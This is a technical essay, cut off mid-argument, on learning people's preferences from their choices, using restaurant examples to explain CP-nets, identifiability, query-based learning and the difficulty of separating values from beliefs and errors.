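Suppose a restaurant has two regular customers. Anna prefers fish to meat whatever the wine, and white wine to red whatever the dish. Ben prefers meat and red wine, also unconditionally. They eat there equally often and always get what they want, so half the dinners they order are fish with white wine and half are meat with red. The restaurant doesn't record who ordered what.

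A net with no arrows encodes this record inefficiently. If it ranks fish and white wine first, Anna's dinner has an empty code but Ben's has a code of two attributes. With an arrow from the main course to the wine, Ben's code is only "meat". Given enough dinners, the learner will add the arrow, producing a net for a customer who wants white wine with fish and red wine with meat. Neither Anna nor Ben has this preference. If the fish runs out, the net will recommend red wine to Anna, who would still like white. If the meat runs out and the only information about Ben is that he is having fish, it will recommend white wine to him, although he would still like red.

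A probabilistic CP-net with the same arrow makes the same mistake, even though it is meant to describe groups. It predicts the sales perfectly by putting fish first half the time, white first whenever there is fish, and red first whenever there is meat. But every customer it describes then has a wine preference that depends on the dish, so it gives both Anna and Ben a probability of zero. Bigot and colleagues acknowledge that their model treats the rows as independent, so it can't express that the people who prefer fish are the same people who prefer white wine.

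In the Renault test on this restaurant, the program can guess the first attribute correctly only half the time, because it knows nothing yet about the dinner. If the first attribute is the main course, the conditional net always gets the wine right, because the main course shows which customer is ordering. If the first attribute is the wine, the net recommends fish either way and is right half the time. Overall, it scores 62.5%.

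A Bayesian network scores 75%, the highest score possible without information about who is ordering, because it can infer the main course from the wine as easily as the reverse. This may partly explain why Bayesian networks did better on the Renault data. Gimenez and Mengin suspect that CP-nets without cycles are too limited to match them.

Clustering recovers Anna's and Ben's actual preferences exactly here, by separating the fish dinners from the meat dinners and learning an unconditional net from each. It also scores 75%, because once the customer picks red wine, Ben's net gives the completion with the shorter code.

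But clustering can make the opposite mistake. If the restaurant's only customer were the original diner, who wants white wine with fish and red with meat, and the kitchen had fish every other evening, the sales record would be the same. Clustering would split her into two people with unconditional preferences, though the single conditional net would be right. The Renault histories have the same ambiguity. Picking a random cluster gave poor results, which shows that the clusters contain different kinds of cars. But the program formed the clusters by grouping similar cars, and one buyer might have been happy with a car from any cluster.

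*Query-based learning of acyclic conditional preference networks from contradictory preferences* (Labernia, Yger and colleagues, 2018) treats contradictions as disagreements between users, and its learner asks questions to find out which attributes affect the preferences. For the questions to help, the learner needs to know who gave each answer. If it asks two customers which wine they want with fish and which with meat, Anna might say white both times and Ben red both times. Their pooled answers are half white and half red for each main course, which correctly shows that the main course doesn't affect the choice of wine. But a learner that sees only those totals can't tell whether the customers disagree or don't care which wine they get.

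## Finding what the choices leave undetermined

Even if a learner observes only one customer, and she never contradicts herself, several structures may fit all her choices. More choices of the same kind may not show which structure is right, however many there are. A structure is *identifiable* from a given kind of data if enough data of that kind would determine it uniquely.

### Twelve nets for one diner

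Suppose dinner has only a main course and a wine, and the learner knows nothing about the diner except that her CP-net has no cycle. If neither attribute depends on the other, each has two possible tables, which makes four nets. If the wine depends on the main course, the main course still has two possible tables. The wine also has two, because its table must put a different wine first in each row for the wine to depend on the main course. That makes another four nets, and there are four more in which the main course depends on the wine.

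The table lists all 12 nets. Each cell gives the values that one net ranks first, and nets in the same row rank the same dinner first.

| Favourite dinner | No dependence | Wine depends on main course | Main course depends on wine |
|---|---|---|---|
| fish, white | fish; white | fish; white with fish, red with meat | white; fish with white, meat with red |
| fish, red | fish; red | fish; red with fish, white with meat | red; fish with red, meat with white |
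| meat, white | meat; white | meat; white with meat, red with fish | white; meat with white, fish with red |
| meat, red | meat; red | meat; red with meat, white with fish | red; meat with red, fish with white |

The diner orders fish with white wine from the full menu. This rules out the nine nets in the lower rows, because with any of them she would have ordered something else. The three nets in the top row remain however many times she orders the same dinner, so her net is not identifiable from full-menu orders.

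Her choices on two other evenings can distinguish the three nets. On one, the kitchen has only meat and she picks a wine. On the other, only red wine is left and she picks a main course.

| Remaining net | Wine when only meat is left | Main course when only red is left |
|---|---|---|
| No dependence | white | fish |
| Wine depends on main course | red | fish |
| Main course depends on wine | white | meat |

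If she drinks red with the meat, only the net in which the wine depends on the main course fits her choices. If she drinks white, the learner also needs to see what she eats on the evening with only red wine. Fish would mean that neither choice depends on the other, and meat would mean that the main course depends on the wine.

She might also pick red when only meat is left and meat when only red is left. None of the 12 nets fits that combination. A diner who wants her wine and main course to match would choose this way, but her net has a cycle. A learner that rules out cycles and stops observing as soon as she picks red with meat would wrongly conclude that she prefers fish to meat with red wine. It would have avoided the mistake by waiting to see which main course she picks when only red is left.

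With more attributes, a full-menu order leaves many more nets possible. Allen, Goldsmith and colleagues (2017), in *Uniform Random Generation and Dominance Testing for CP-Nets*, count 488 nets without cycles for three two-valued attributes and 481,776 for four. Three such attributes give 8 alternatives and four give 16. By symmetry, each alternative is the favourite in an equal share of the nets, so one full-menu order leaves 61 nets for three attributes and 30,111 for four.

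### Conditions that never vary

The diner's wine table was incomplete until the fish ran out. Sometimes a less direct shortage can also fill in a missing row. Suppose she likes cake after white wine and cheese after red. On an ordinary evening she drinks white, so the learner never observes what she eats after red. It could observe this if the white wine ran out. It could also observe it if the fish ran out, because she would then choose red. Bigot and colleagues propose using sales from periods of shortage to fill in missing rows. They assume that customers' preferences stay the same during a shortage.

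Some rows may stay blank because the person has no preference to record. *Probabilistic Conditional Preference Networks* gives the example of someone who has no favourite colour for motorbikes because he doesn't like motorbikes.

Conditions can also vary, but only together. If the fish runs out only on Mondays and the diner drinks red on Mondays, her choice of wine could depend on the main course or on the day. *Representing Preferences as Ceteris Paribus Comparatives* (Doyle and Wellman, 1994) gives a more extreme example, with five kinds of people ranked by height and weight. Four are tall or medium, and thin or trim, in every combination. The fifth is short and fat. The two rules are that taller is better and thinner is better, other things equal. Neither rule ranks the fifth kind against any of the others, because it differs from them all in both height and weight. Doyle and Wellman point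 out that fictitious individuals would solve the problem. If someone could be short and trim, they would rank above the short, fat person and below the tall, trim one. For a learner, this would mean asking about dinners that the restaurant doesn't serve.

### Which attribute affects which

Even if two attributes vary freely, sales data may not show which one affects the other. The restaurant sales in the previous section fitted two nets whose arrows pointed in opposite directions, and this would have happened with any other numbers. The share of customers who buy a given dinner can always be split in two ways:

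P(main course) × P(wine, given main course) = P(wine) × P(main course, given wine).

A Bayesian network with an arrow from the main course to the wine stores the probabilities on the left, and one with the opposite arrow stores those on the right. Both reproduce the sales data exactly, so more sales data can't help the learner choose between them. Bigot and colleagues explain that dependence between attributes is symmetric in a Bayesian network but has a direction in a CP-net. A probability in the Bayesian network describes what people drank with the meat they ordered, not what they would drink if they had to have meat.

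A learned Bayesian network still shows which attributes are linked and sometimes the direction of the link. Suppose the starter and the main course both affect the wine, but not each other. They will be unrelated across all sales but related among customers who drink red, because if the starter doesn't explain the red wine, the main course probably does. In a network with only two arrows, both must point towards the wine to produce this pattern.

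For a single diner with consistent preferences, full-menu sales don't even show a link, because her dinner never varies.

### Trade-offs that a CP-net leaves out

With dessert added, there are 27 possible sets of circumstances, since each of the three attributes can be free or fixed at either of its two values. Seeing the diner's optimal choice in all 27 tells the learner her CP-net but not her complete ranking. Fourteen complete rankings fit the net, and they all lead to the same 27 choices because an optimal choice never requires a trade-off.

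To learn about trade-offs, the restaurant has to make her give something up. Suppose a set menu offers fish with either red wine and cake or white wine and fruit. Nine of the 14 rankings remain if she chooses the red wine and cake, and five remain if she chooses the white wine and fruit. But her CP-net is the same either way, so the learner needs another representation, such as scores, to record her choice.

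### Attributes that nobody recorded

An observer can also miss something that affects the person's choices. Wellman and Doyle (1991), in *Preferential Semantics for Goals*, give the example of a hungry monkey that wants bananas. The monkey may also care how long it takes to get them, how good they are and whether it slips on a peel along the way, so it would sometimes rather go without. An observer who records only whether it has bananas can't explain why.

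A missing attribute can also make a preference seem to depend on something it doesn't. Suppose the diner chooses her wine only by the weather, white on warm evenings and red on cold ones. The fishing boats stay in harbour when it is cold, so the restaurant has fish only on warm evenings. If nobody records the weather, her orders look like those of someone who wants white wine with fish and red with meat. The waiter can discover the difference only on a warm evening when the fish has sold out, because she would then order white wine with meat.

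If the supply of fish had nothing to do with the weather, she would sometimes order red and sometimes white with the same main course. The waiter would at least notice that something was wrong, although he might attribute it to whim. When a restaurant pools its customers' orders, as with Anna and Ben, the missing attribute is who is eating.

### Different attributes for the same dinners

All the attributes may be on record, and the structure may still depend on how the learner has divided the dinners into attributes. Suppose it replaces the colour of the wine with the pairing, which is a match if the wine is white with fish or red with meat and a clash otherwise. The original diner's ranking of the four dinners stays the same:

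| Rank | Main course | Wine colour | Pairing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | fish | white | match |
| 2 | fish | red | clash |
| 3 | meat | red | match |
| 4 | meat | white | clash |

If the wine is described by its colour, her preference depends on the main course. If it is described by whether it matches the main course, her preferences are separable, because she always prefers a match to a clash and fish to meat. The reverse is true of someone who wants white wine whatever she eats. Her preference for colour doesn't depend on the main course, but her preference for pairing does, since she wants a match with fish and a clash with meat.

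The new attributes also remove the cycle for the diner who wants her wine and main course to match. If she ranks fish with white first, then meat with red, then fish with red, she too prefers a match to a clash and fish to meat, other things equal. She and the original diner now have the same net. They differ only on whether fish with a clashing wine beats meat with a matching one, a trade-off this net does not settle. Boutilier and colleagues also suggest removing a cycle by merging the attributes into one, here a "meal" attribute with four values, but they add that this makes the description longer.

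Wellman and Doyle show how much the choice of attributes matters by returning to the person who wants a raincoat when it rains but not when it is dry. They add two attributes, "raincoat while out of the rain" and "no raincoat while out of the rain". When she is out of the rain, putting on the coat now changes these attributes too, so other things are never equal. That leaves only comparisons in the rain, so she now counts as wanting a raincoat unconditionally. Wellman and Doyle prove that for any feature a person wants in some circumstances and not in others, one choice of attributes makes the feature desirable and another makes its absence desirable.

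They also suggest that her deeper preference is to be dry. Her choices about raincoats fit this description as well as they fit the conditional one, that she prefers to wear a raincoat when it rains. Offering her an umbrella might show which description is right, because if she only wants to stay dry, she could then leave the coat at home.

### When an attribute is a quantity

A learner could in principle observe every comparison if each attribute takes one of a few values, but not if an attribute is a quantity, such as price or portion size. In *Preference Identification*, Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2017) find that a large number of choices may not give a good approximation of a person's preferences, even if an infinite number would determine them exactly.

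Suppose the diner chooses between portions of ice cream, from none to a litre, and always prefers more. A second person likes having none exactly as much as having a full litre. She likes a thousandth of a litre least, and above that she prefers more. If all the portions on offer are larger than a thousandth of a litre, the two make the same choices. Offering a smaller portion might tell them apart, but it would not rule out a third person whose least favourite portion is a millionth of a litre. After any finite number of choices, someone like this still fits the data.

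An infinite set of choices would rule them all out if it included portions arbitrarily close to every possible size and the diner's preferences were *continuous*. Continuity means that if she strictly prefers one portion to another, she also strictly prefers any portion close enough to the first to any portion close enough to the second. Her choices and continuity would together settle how she compares the portions she was never offered. A finite experiment leaves gaps between the tested sizes, and her preferences within those gaps could be almost anything, even if they are continuous.

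Chambers and colleagues prove that the approximation can fail completely. Whatever the person's real preferences, a learner can choose continuous preferences that fit all the data so far but get closer to indifference between everything as the data grow. These preferences match hers on the portions in the experiment but swing up and down between them.

In the later *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data*, the same economists prove that the learner will converge on a single preference if the set of alternatives meets some technical requirements and three further conditions hold:

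- The experiments eventually include alternatives arbitrarily close to every possible one, and compare every pair of the alternatives they use.
- The learner considers only *locally strict* preferences. This means that if one alternative is at least as good as another, there are alternatives arbitrarily close to these two with a strict preference in the same direction. It excludes broad regions of indifference.
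- The set of preferences under consideration is closed, so that if a series of them approaches a limit, the limit is also in the set.

The ice cream example violates the last condition if the learner considers every locally strict preference. Each of the odd preferences is locally strict, but the limit they approach isn't, because it ranks having no ice cream as equal to every other portion. When all the conditions hold and the person's own preference is among those the learner considers, the learner will converge on it, no matter which preference that fits the choices it picks at each stage.

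One way to satisfy the conditions on preferences is to assume monotonicity, which means that a person choosing between bundles of goods always strictly prefers a bundle with more of every good. Together with a weak form of transitivity, this makes the set of possible preferences closed and locally strict. Monotonicity helps because each choice then provides information about many other bundles. If she takes one bundle over another, she must also prefer any bundle with more of every good than the one she took to any bundle with less of every good than the one she rejected. The assumption excludes anyone who would rather have no ice cream than a tiny portion.

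The convergence result also holds without monotonicity for people who rank lotteries by expected utility, as long as they aren't indifferent between all of them. According to *Preference Identification*, monotonicity would be unreasonable in some settings, such as assigning children to schools, because it would require everyone to rank the schools in the same order.

If the learner assumes monotonicity as the choices accumulate, then under suitable conditions either no monotone preference fits them any more or the ones that fit become arbitrarily similar. The second outcome doesn't prove the assumption, because complete indifference is compatible with any set of choices. Someone who doesn't care how much she gets but habitually takes the larger bundle would look just like someone who wants more.

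The later paper also allows for mistakes. The learner picks the preference that contradicts the fewest choices, without needing the person's error rate as an input. It still converges on her true preference if the pairs come up at random, ties have zero probability and she is always more likely to follow her preference than to go against it. But the guarantee may require a huge amount of data. For lotteries over three prizes and a chance of error that stays below some level under one half, halving the permitted inaccuracy multiplies the bound on the number of choices by about 65,000, though the bound may be pessimistic.

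Scores are harder to recover than rankings. Even if the fitted rankings converge, the numbers that a learner attaches to them may not.

### Reporting what the fitting structures share

A learner with a limited record can check how much of its result the choices actually support:

1. List the structures that fit the choices as well as the learned one, or draw a sample of them.
2. Find the comparisons on which they disagree.
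3. Report only the comparisons on which they all agree, and mark the others as open.

After the diner orders fish with white wine from the full menu, three of the 12 nets remain. They all rank that dinner above the other three, which her order already showed, but they differ on the remaining three pairs. If she then chooses red wine when only meat is left, a single net remains, and it ranks all six pairs. But if the learner also allows cycles, the net of the diner who wants a match fits these choices too. Only four pairs are settled in that case: the three from her first order, and meat with red over meat with white. The other two rankings depend on assuming there is no cycle, and a careful report would include that assumption.

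Listing every net soon becomes impractical, since five two-valued attributes already allow about 158 billion nets. Allen and colleagues provide an algorithm that draws nets at random with equal probability. It generates 100 nets with ten two-valued attributes, and up to four parents per attribute, in about a quarter of a second.

Giving every net an equal probability is hard because some graphs allow many more nets than others. Five attributes linked in a chain allow 32 nets, but if four of them are parents of the fifth, there are over a million. A program that picked one of these two graphs at random and then filled in its tables at random would produce each chain net about 32,000 times as often as each of the others, so it would greatly overstate how often the fitting nets have simple dependences.

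The simplest way to use such an algorithm is to discard the nets that don't fit, but this works only for short records. With ten attributes, one net in 1,024 fits a single full-menu order, and after a few more informative choices almost none do. The learner could instead run Siler's algorithm repeatedly, trying possible parents in a different order each time and filling in blank rows at random. In the pizzeria example, this would find both the net in which mushrooms depend on pepperoni and the one in which they depend on peppers. But it may miss other nets that fit, so agreement among the nets it finds is evidence, but not proof, that a comparison is settled.

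If the learner already knows the graph, it may not need to list anything. *Probabilistic Conditional Preference Networks* proves that for tree-shaped graphs, a program can check in time proportional to the number of attributes whether some way of filling in the blank rows would entail a given comparison. Running the check in both directions shows whether the rows could be filled in to rank the pair either way. If they could, the learner should leave the pair unranked.

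The result also depends on which forms of model the learner considers. A lexicographic tree ranks every pair, so if the learner considers only trees and just one fits the choices, it will report that no pairs are undetermined. Scores might fit the same choices but rank some pairs differently. Gilbert and colleagues' method, which makes a prediction only when all the simplest fitting models agree, has a similar limitation because it ignores more complex models that fit equally well.

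Some disagreements between the nets don't matter in practice. As long as the kitchen has fish and white wine, the waiter can serve the diner her favourite dinner without knowing which of the three nets is right.

### Choosing the simplest structure

Many learners resolve the remaining uncertainty by choosing the simplest structure that fits the observed choices. Trying small sets of parents first has this effect, as does Gimenez and Mengin's penalty for long descriptions.

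One harmless simplification is to exclude nets with redundant arrows. An arrow can point from the main course to the wine even if both rows of the wine table put white first. Allen and colleagues call such nets degenerate, because the arrow makes no difference to any comparison. Counting them separately would give 20 nets for two attributes instead of 12. *The Complexity of Learning Acyclic Conditional Preference Networks* (2018) excludes them by definition, which is only a convention about how to write a net.

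Choosing between nets that disagree about dinners is different. After the diner's full-menu order, the simplest of the three remaining nets is the one with no dependence, and it predicts that she will want white wine with meat. Her choices support this no more than they support the prediction that she will want red. A learner that picks this net is assuming that one attribute seldom affects the preference on another. That may be reasonable for people in general, and it could be tested on customers whose preferences are better known, but the learner hasn't observed it in her. The earlier guarantee for 600 choices doesn't help the learner decide, because it applies equally to every net that fits her choices and stays within the parent limit.

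Which structure is simplest also depends on the attributes used to describe the options. If one learner describes the wine by its colour, the simplest net that fits her order ranks fish over meat and white over red. If another describes the wine by whether it matches the food, the simplest net ranks fish over meat and a match over a clash. When only meat is left, the first learner will choose white wine for her and the second will choose red, although both saw the same order and chose the simplest net that fit it.

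## Asking questions to settle what is undetermined

A learner can ask questions instead of assuming that the simplest structure is right. The diner's order of fish with white wine left three of the 12 nets possible. Without waiting for the kitchen to run out of anything, a waiter could choose among them by asking which wine she would want with meat and which main course she would want with red wine.

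Each of these questions compares two dinners. Computer scientists call "do you prefer this one to that one?" a *membership query*, because it asks whether a pair belongs to the person's preferences. In an *equivalence query*, the learner proposes a whole structure and asks whether it is right. If it isn't, the person gives a counterexample, a pair of alternatives that the structure gets wrong. Koriche and Zanuttini (2010), in a paper also called *Learning Conditional Preference Networks*, prove that CP-nets without cycles can be learned efficiently with both kinds of query, but not with equivalence queries alone.

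Few people could check a whole CP-net by reading it, so Koriche and Zanuttini suggest that the learner act on its net and wait for the person to correct it. In their example, a domestic robot lays out evening clothes for Susan, who is always late. If the outfit is wrong, she changes one garment and leaves, and the two outfits form a swap that the robot's net ordered incorrectly. The robot saves its membership queries for the next morning.

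### Why corrections are not enough

Suppose a product has a colour, red or white, and 1,023 other features that can each be present or absent. A customer prefers red unless ten particular features are all present, in which case she prefers white. The learner knows all this except which ten features matter, and there are about 3 × 10²³ possible sets of ten.

If the learner proposes that she always prefers red, she can point to a product with all 1,023 features. She would want that product in white whichever ten features matter, so her answer rules out none of the possible sets. If the learner then proposes a set of ten, she can point to a product with exactly those features, which she would want in red. That answer rules out only the proposed set.

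Koriche and Zanuttini's proof uses a family of nets like this one, in which the number of parents grows slowly with the number of attributes. With a fixed limit of two parents, a learner could try every pair of possible parents. The proof also assumes that the person may always give the least helpful counterexample. Real customers are probably more helpful, but a learner that only receives corrections cannot choose which ones it gets.

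### Finding a parent by halving the possibilities

Membership queries give the learner that control. Suppose the diner had white wine on Monday and red on Friday, both times with a free choice of wine, and the two dinners differed in eight other attributes:

1. starter
2. bread
3. main course (fish on Monday, meat on Friday)
4. side dish
5. sauce
6. dessert
7. table
8. music

At least one of these must affect her choice of wine. Testing them one at a time could take seven questions. The learner instead describes a dinner that takes its first few attributes from Friday and the rest from Monday, and asks which wine she would want with it.

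| Attributes from Friday | Main course | Wine she prefers | A parent must be among |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | meat | red | 1–4 |
| 1–2 | fish | white | 3–4 |
| 1–3 | meat | red | 3 |

She prefers white when only the first two attributes come from Friday, and red when the third, the main course, does too. Changing the main course alone changed her preference, so the main course is a parent of the wine. Each answer halves the number of candidates, so finding a parent among eight attributes takes three questions, and among 1,024 it takes ten.

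If the wine has several parents, the search finds one of them, and a later correction starts a search for the next. For example, Susan likes a red shirt when her jacket and trousers are the same colour and a white one when they differ. She wears a black jacket on the first two evenings, with black trousers on the first and white trousers on the second. The robot needs two questions to discover that the trousers matter. It can't discover from those evenings that the jacket matters too, because she wore the same jacket on both.

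Koriche and Zanuttini prove that their algorithm needs at most *e*⌈log₂ *n*⌉ membership queries for a net with *e* arrows and *n* attributes. The number of equivalence queries is at most one more than the total number of arrows and table rows. The diner's net for main course, wine and dessert has one arrow and four rows, so learning it takes at most six equivalence queries. It also takes at most four membership queries if the restaurant records ten attributes, and at most ten if it records 1,000. Attributes that don't affect her preferences therefore add very few queries. Large tables, however, can require many equivalence queries. The customer with ten relevant features needs about 100 membership queries, but the table for colour has 1,024 rows, so the limit on equivalence queries is 1,045.

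The algorithm requires each correction to be a swap. Koriche and Zanuttini have another algorithm that accepts any pair if every attribute has at most one parent. In their example, the robot lists three flights in order of predicted preference and Susan books the second. The robot then asks 14 questions to learn that her choice of ticket class depends on the time of departure, which depends on the day. That is efficient by the theory's standards, but many people would find 14 questions about one booking annoying.

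### Using comparisons alone

Equivalence queries make the learner's job easier because the person has to find the mistakes. Alanazi and colleagues study how many swaps a learner must ask about if it can use only membership queries. They use the *teaching dimension*, which is based on a teacher who already knows the person's net and shows a learner enough swaps to rule out every other net. The teaching dimension is the fewest swaps the teacher needs for the hardest net. A learner that doesn't know the net can't be sure of finding it with fewer questions.

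Their formulas give the following figures for ten two-valued attributes:

| Parents allowed per attribute | Teaching dimension |
|---|---|
| none | 10 |
| at most one | 20 to 29 |
| at most two | 60 to 77 |
| any number | 5,120 |

Without a limit on parents, the teacher may have to show all 5,120 swaps, even if the person's preferences are separable. For all the learner knows, she might prefer white wine with every combination of the other nine attributes except one, and only the swap for that combination would show whether the exception exists. If the learner knew in advance that her preferences were separable, ten swaps would be enough. The number of questions needed therefore depends on which possibilities the learner has to rule out, as well as on how complicated the person's preferences are.

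If each attribute has at most two parents, the teacher has to show that no pair of attributes creates an exception. Six well-chosen dinners can cover every combination of values for every pair of the nine other attributes, so about six swaps per attribute are enough, plus a few to identify the parents.

Alanazi and colleagues also give algorithms that use only membership queries and come close to these limits. One version, for nets with at most one parent per attribute, can tolerate some missing or wrong answers. But they argue that no algorithm using only membership queries can keep the number of questions logarithmic in the number of attributes, as Koriche and Zanuttini's does. Such a learner has to check for exceptions itself, whereas Susan's robot waits for her to run into one. The robot therefore asks fewer questions, but it never knows whether its net is right or the exceptions just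 haven't come up yet.

### A learner that settles for an approximate net

*Learning CP-net Preferences Online from User Queries*, by Guerin, Allen and Goldsmith, presents an algorithm that aims to approximate the user's net rather than find it exactly. The algorithm first asks a guitar buyer, for example, for her general preference on each attribute, such as whether she usually prefers red or gold. It then asks her to compare randomly chosen pairs of guitars, which may differ in several attributes. It searches for each attribute's parents as Dimopoulos and colleagues' algorithm does, but accepts a set of parents only once it has a required number of relevant answers and a table that fits them. If no set meets these conditions, it uses her general preference for that attribute, so it always returns a net.

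They tested it on simulated users, each with a random net. The results below are averages over 30 trials, for nets with about as many arrows as attributes and a requirement of ten answers per attribute. These averages count only pairs that the user's own net could rank.

| Attributes | Learned net agreed | Disagreed | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 98% | 1% | 0% |
| 6 | 94% | 4% | 2% |
| 8 | 77% | 3% | 20% |
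| 10 | 65% | 2% | 33% |
| 12 | 65% | 2% | 34% |

The learned nets were seldom wrong, but they left many pairs unranked when there were more attributes. This was partly because the researchers used a quick test for ranking pairs, which misses some comparisons that a net entails.

Requiring more answers per attribute did not always help. With 12 attributes, raising the requirement from 10 to 20 reduced agreement from 65% to 42%, while disagreement fell to 1%. Guerin and colleagues think overfitting caused the drop in agreement, and report that 8 to 14 answers per attribute often worked best. Ten attributes could therefore require around a hundred questions, although one answer can count for several attributes.

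Setting the limit on parents too low also made the learner undecided more often than wrong, and when it is undecided it can ask another question. For dense nets with seven attributes and up to five parents per attribute, agreement was 90% when the learner allowed five parents, 70% with four and 25% with one. Disagreement stayed between 2% and 4%.

### Whether people can describe their own preferences

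The simulated users could say exactly which value they preferred in most circumstances. Real people may not be able to, and they may not mean what the learner thinks they mean. When the diner says she prefers fish to meat, a CP-net records that she prefers fish when everything else is equal. But she may be comparing the best fish dinner she can think of with the best meat dinner. If she wants her wine to match her food, she could truthfully say "fish" and still prefer meat when the only open bottle is red.

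Da Silva Neves and Kaci, in *A Psychological Study of Comparative Non-monotonic Preferences Semantics*, tested several interpretations on 30 psychology students in Toulouse. The students ranked eight menus that combined fish or meat, white or red wine, and ice cream or cake, and also compared 31 pairs. From each student's answers, the researchers extracted general preferences such as "fish over meat". These preferences contradicted one another for about 37% of the students under the "other things equal" reading, and for none under a reading on which at least one fish menu beats every meat menu.

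The second reading implies much less, so it is harder to contradict. It also came closer to predicting the students' favourite menus, but both readings predicted their full rankings about equally well. The study therefore doesn't show that people usually mean the second reading. It does suggest that a learner should describe the rest of the dinner when asking "fish or meat?", as a swap question does.

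It is harder still for people to write the whole net themselves. In one experiment, whose instructions appear in Thomas Allen's 2016 tutorial slides on CP-nets, participants were asked to draw "a map" of how they had made their decisions by filling in a template diagram and tables. Siler cites two works as evidence that non-experts struggle to write a net that matches their stated preferences, let alone their actual choices, but this evidence is thin. One is an unpublished master's project by John Fike. The other, *Beyond theory and data in preference modeling* (Allen, Chen and colleagues, 2015), argues that researchers should test preference models in controlled experiments with people, and describes the design of one.

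Psychologists have more general reasons for doubt. Allen, Siler and Goldsmith (2017), in *Learning Tree-Structured CP-nets with Local Search*, cite findings that people's reported preferences often conflict with their choices, and that thinking about their preferences often leaves people less satisfied with what they choose. They also describe a survey in which people ranked ten kinds of sushi and then rated them. In 68% of cases, the ratings implied a different order from the ranking made minutes before. The inconsistency may be small, though. Ten items form 45 pairs, and if one reversed pair counts as a different order, someone who reversed each pair with only 2.5% probability would give a different order 68% of the time.

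### Wrong answers and hypothetical dinners

A single wrong answer can still lead a binary search to the wrong conclusion. Suppose the diner answers the first question, about Monday and Friday, wrongly and says "white". The learner discards the first four attributes, including the main course. Even if she answers the remaining questions correctly, the learner wrongly concludes that the sauce determines her wine. If she answers each question correctly 89% of the time, like the person who gave the same answers to 80% of a repeated test, a search with three questions has about a 70% chance of containing no mistakes, and one with ten questions has about a 30% chance.

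The learner can check its result by repeating just two questions, those about the dinners on either side of the final answer. In this example, both dinners come with meat and differ only in the sauce. If she now says "red" to both, something went wrong.

Mistakes also reduce how much information each answer provides. A question that splits the remaining possibilities evenly provides one bit if the answer is certain to be right, but only about half a bit if it is right 89% of the time. Asking can still be much better than waiting for a relevant choice to come up. In Siler's simulation with few constraints, some rows of a table came up in only about one choice in 444, and even an unreliable answer about such a row provides more information than hundreds of orders for the same favourite dinner.

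This calculation assumes that the mistakes are random. But the diner may say she would drink red with meat because people usually do, and then order white with meat when the fish runs out. If asked again, she would give the same wrong answer, and the learner would become more confident in it. The risk is probably greatest for the questions the learner most needs to ask, since they concern dinners she rarely or never chooses. The search makes this worse by mixing attributes from different evenings, which can produce dinners nobody would serve.

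A learner can limit the risk by asking only when a real choice has raised a question, as Susan's robot does. When a person makes different choices in what look like the same circumstances, Siler similarly suggests asking her which choice is usual and when she would prefer the other. Researchers can also make the questions less hypothetical by telling people that they will receive one of the options they choose, picked at random. When that is impractical, the learner should record which rows of its net come only from answers, and check them the next time the fish runs out.

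## Separating what people value from their beliefs and mistakes

Suppose a learner has watched a commuter for years and found that she carries an umbrella when her phone forecasts rain and leaves it at home otherwise. It records the forecast as the parent attribute of the umbrella, with two rows in the table. The table predicts her choices perfectly, but at least three explanations fit them:

- Her preference really depends on the forecast. She would feel foolish without an umbrella after a rain warning, even if the day stayed dry.
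- She always wants to stay dry, and she believes the forecast.
- The rain symbol on her phone triggers a habit. She picks up the umbrella without considering whether she wants it.

All three predict the same behaviour on ordinary mornings. To tell them apart, the learner needs to observe her on mornings when she knows the forecast is wrong, for example because she has just seen a newer satellite picture.

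| Explanation | Phone forecasts rain, she knows it will be dry | Phone forecasts dry weather, she knows it will rain |
|---|---|---|
| Preference that depends on the forecast | takes the umbrella | leaves it |
| Constant wish to stay dry, plus a belief | leaves it | takes it |
| Habit | takes it | leaves it |

A few such mornings would confirm the second explanation or rule it out, but the preference and the habit predict the same behavior each time. Her reaction might distinguish them if a friend took the umbrella out of her bag on a dry day with a rain warning. She would probably be annoyed if she wanted it there, but might not care if she had packed it out of habit. The observer then has to assume that her reaction reflects her values better than her packing did.

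The difference matters for an assistant program that packs her bag and has a better forecast than her phone. If she wants to stay dry, the program should follow the better forecast. If her preference depends on the phone's forecast, it should follow the phone. If she acts from habit, the program can't learn from her choices what she would like.

As with the raincoat, a constant wish to stay dry can look like a conditional preference. Suppose the commuter loses 1 point by carrying the umbrella and 10 by getting wet, and the umbrella always keeps her dry. When she thinks the chance of rain is 80%, going without the umbrella has an expected loss of 8 points, so she takes it. When she thinks the chance is 5%, the expected loss is 0.5, so she leaves it. She switches at 10%. If she instead switches at a forecast of 20%, she may mind getting wet only half as much, or she may think rain is only half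 as likely as the forecast suggests, and an observer would see the same choices either way.

### Any values can fit any behaviour

More observation would help with the commuter, but Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that observation alone can't solve the general problem. They assume that the observer already knows the person's whole *policy*, meaning what she would do in every situation, including mornings with wrong forecasts. They treat the policy as the product of two things that nobody can observe. A *reward function* R gives each action in each situation a number for how much she values it. A *planner* p turns the reward function into a policy, errors included. The pair fits her policy π if

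p(R) = π.

Every reward function fits every policy, because the planner, which maps reward functions to policies, can produce the same policy whatever the reward function is. Armstrong and Mindermann also describe three "degenerate" pairs of planner and reward function that fit whatever the person does.

| Planner | Reward function | What this would mean |
|---|---|---|
| produces π whatever the rewards | 0 for everything | she wants nothing and acts purely from habit |
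| takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | she wants to do exactly what she does |
| takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | she wants to do anything else and always fails |

The habit and the forecast-dependent preference are mild versions of the first two rows. Observing what the commuter does when the forecast is wrong doesn't rule out the extreme versions. If she leaves her umbrella at home when she knows the forecast is wrong, the second row still fits her choice, as long as the reward for carrying the umbrella applies only when she believes the forecast.

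A sensible explanation of someone's behavior also has an opposite that fits the behavior equally well. For any planner p, let −p be the planner that responds to each reward function as p would respond to its negative. Then −p applied to −R gives the same policy as p applied to R. For example, a commuter who wants to stay dry and plans well behaves exactly like one who wants to get soaked but chooses the actions that best avoid it.

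An AI system that picks the wrong pair could do great harm while trying to help. Armstrong and Mindermann measure this by *regret*, the gap between what a policy achieves and the best possible result. They apply a theorem by Everitt and colleagues that whatever the AI does, its regret is at least half of the largest regret possible for some reward function. Without assumptions about the planner, the AI can't rule out that this function is the person's.

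### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

A natural reply is that the backwards planner is absurd, and that a learner should prefer simpler explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. They argue that degenerate pairs are close to the shortest possible:

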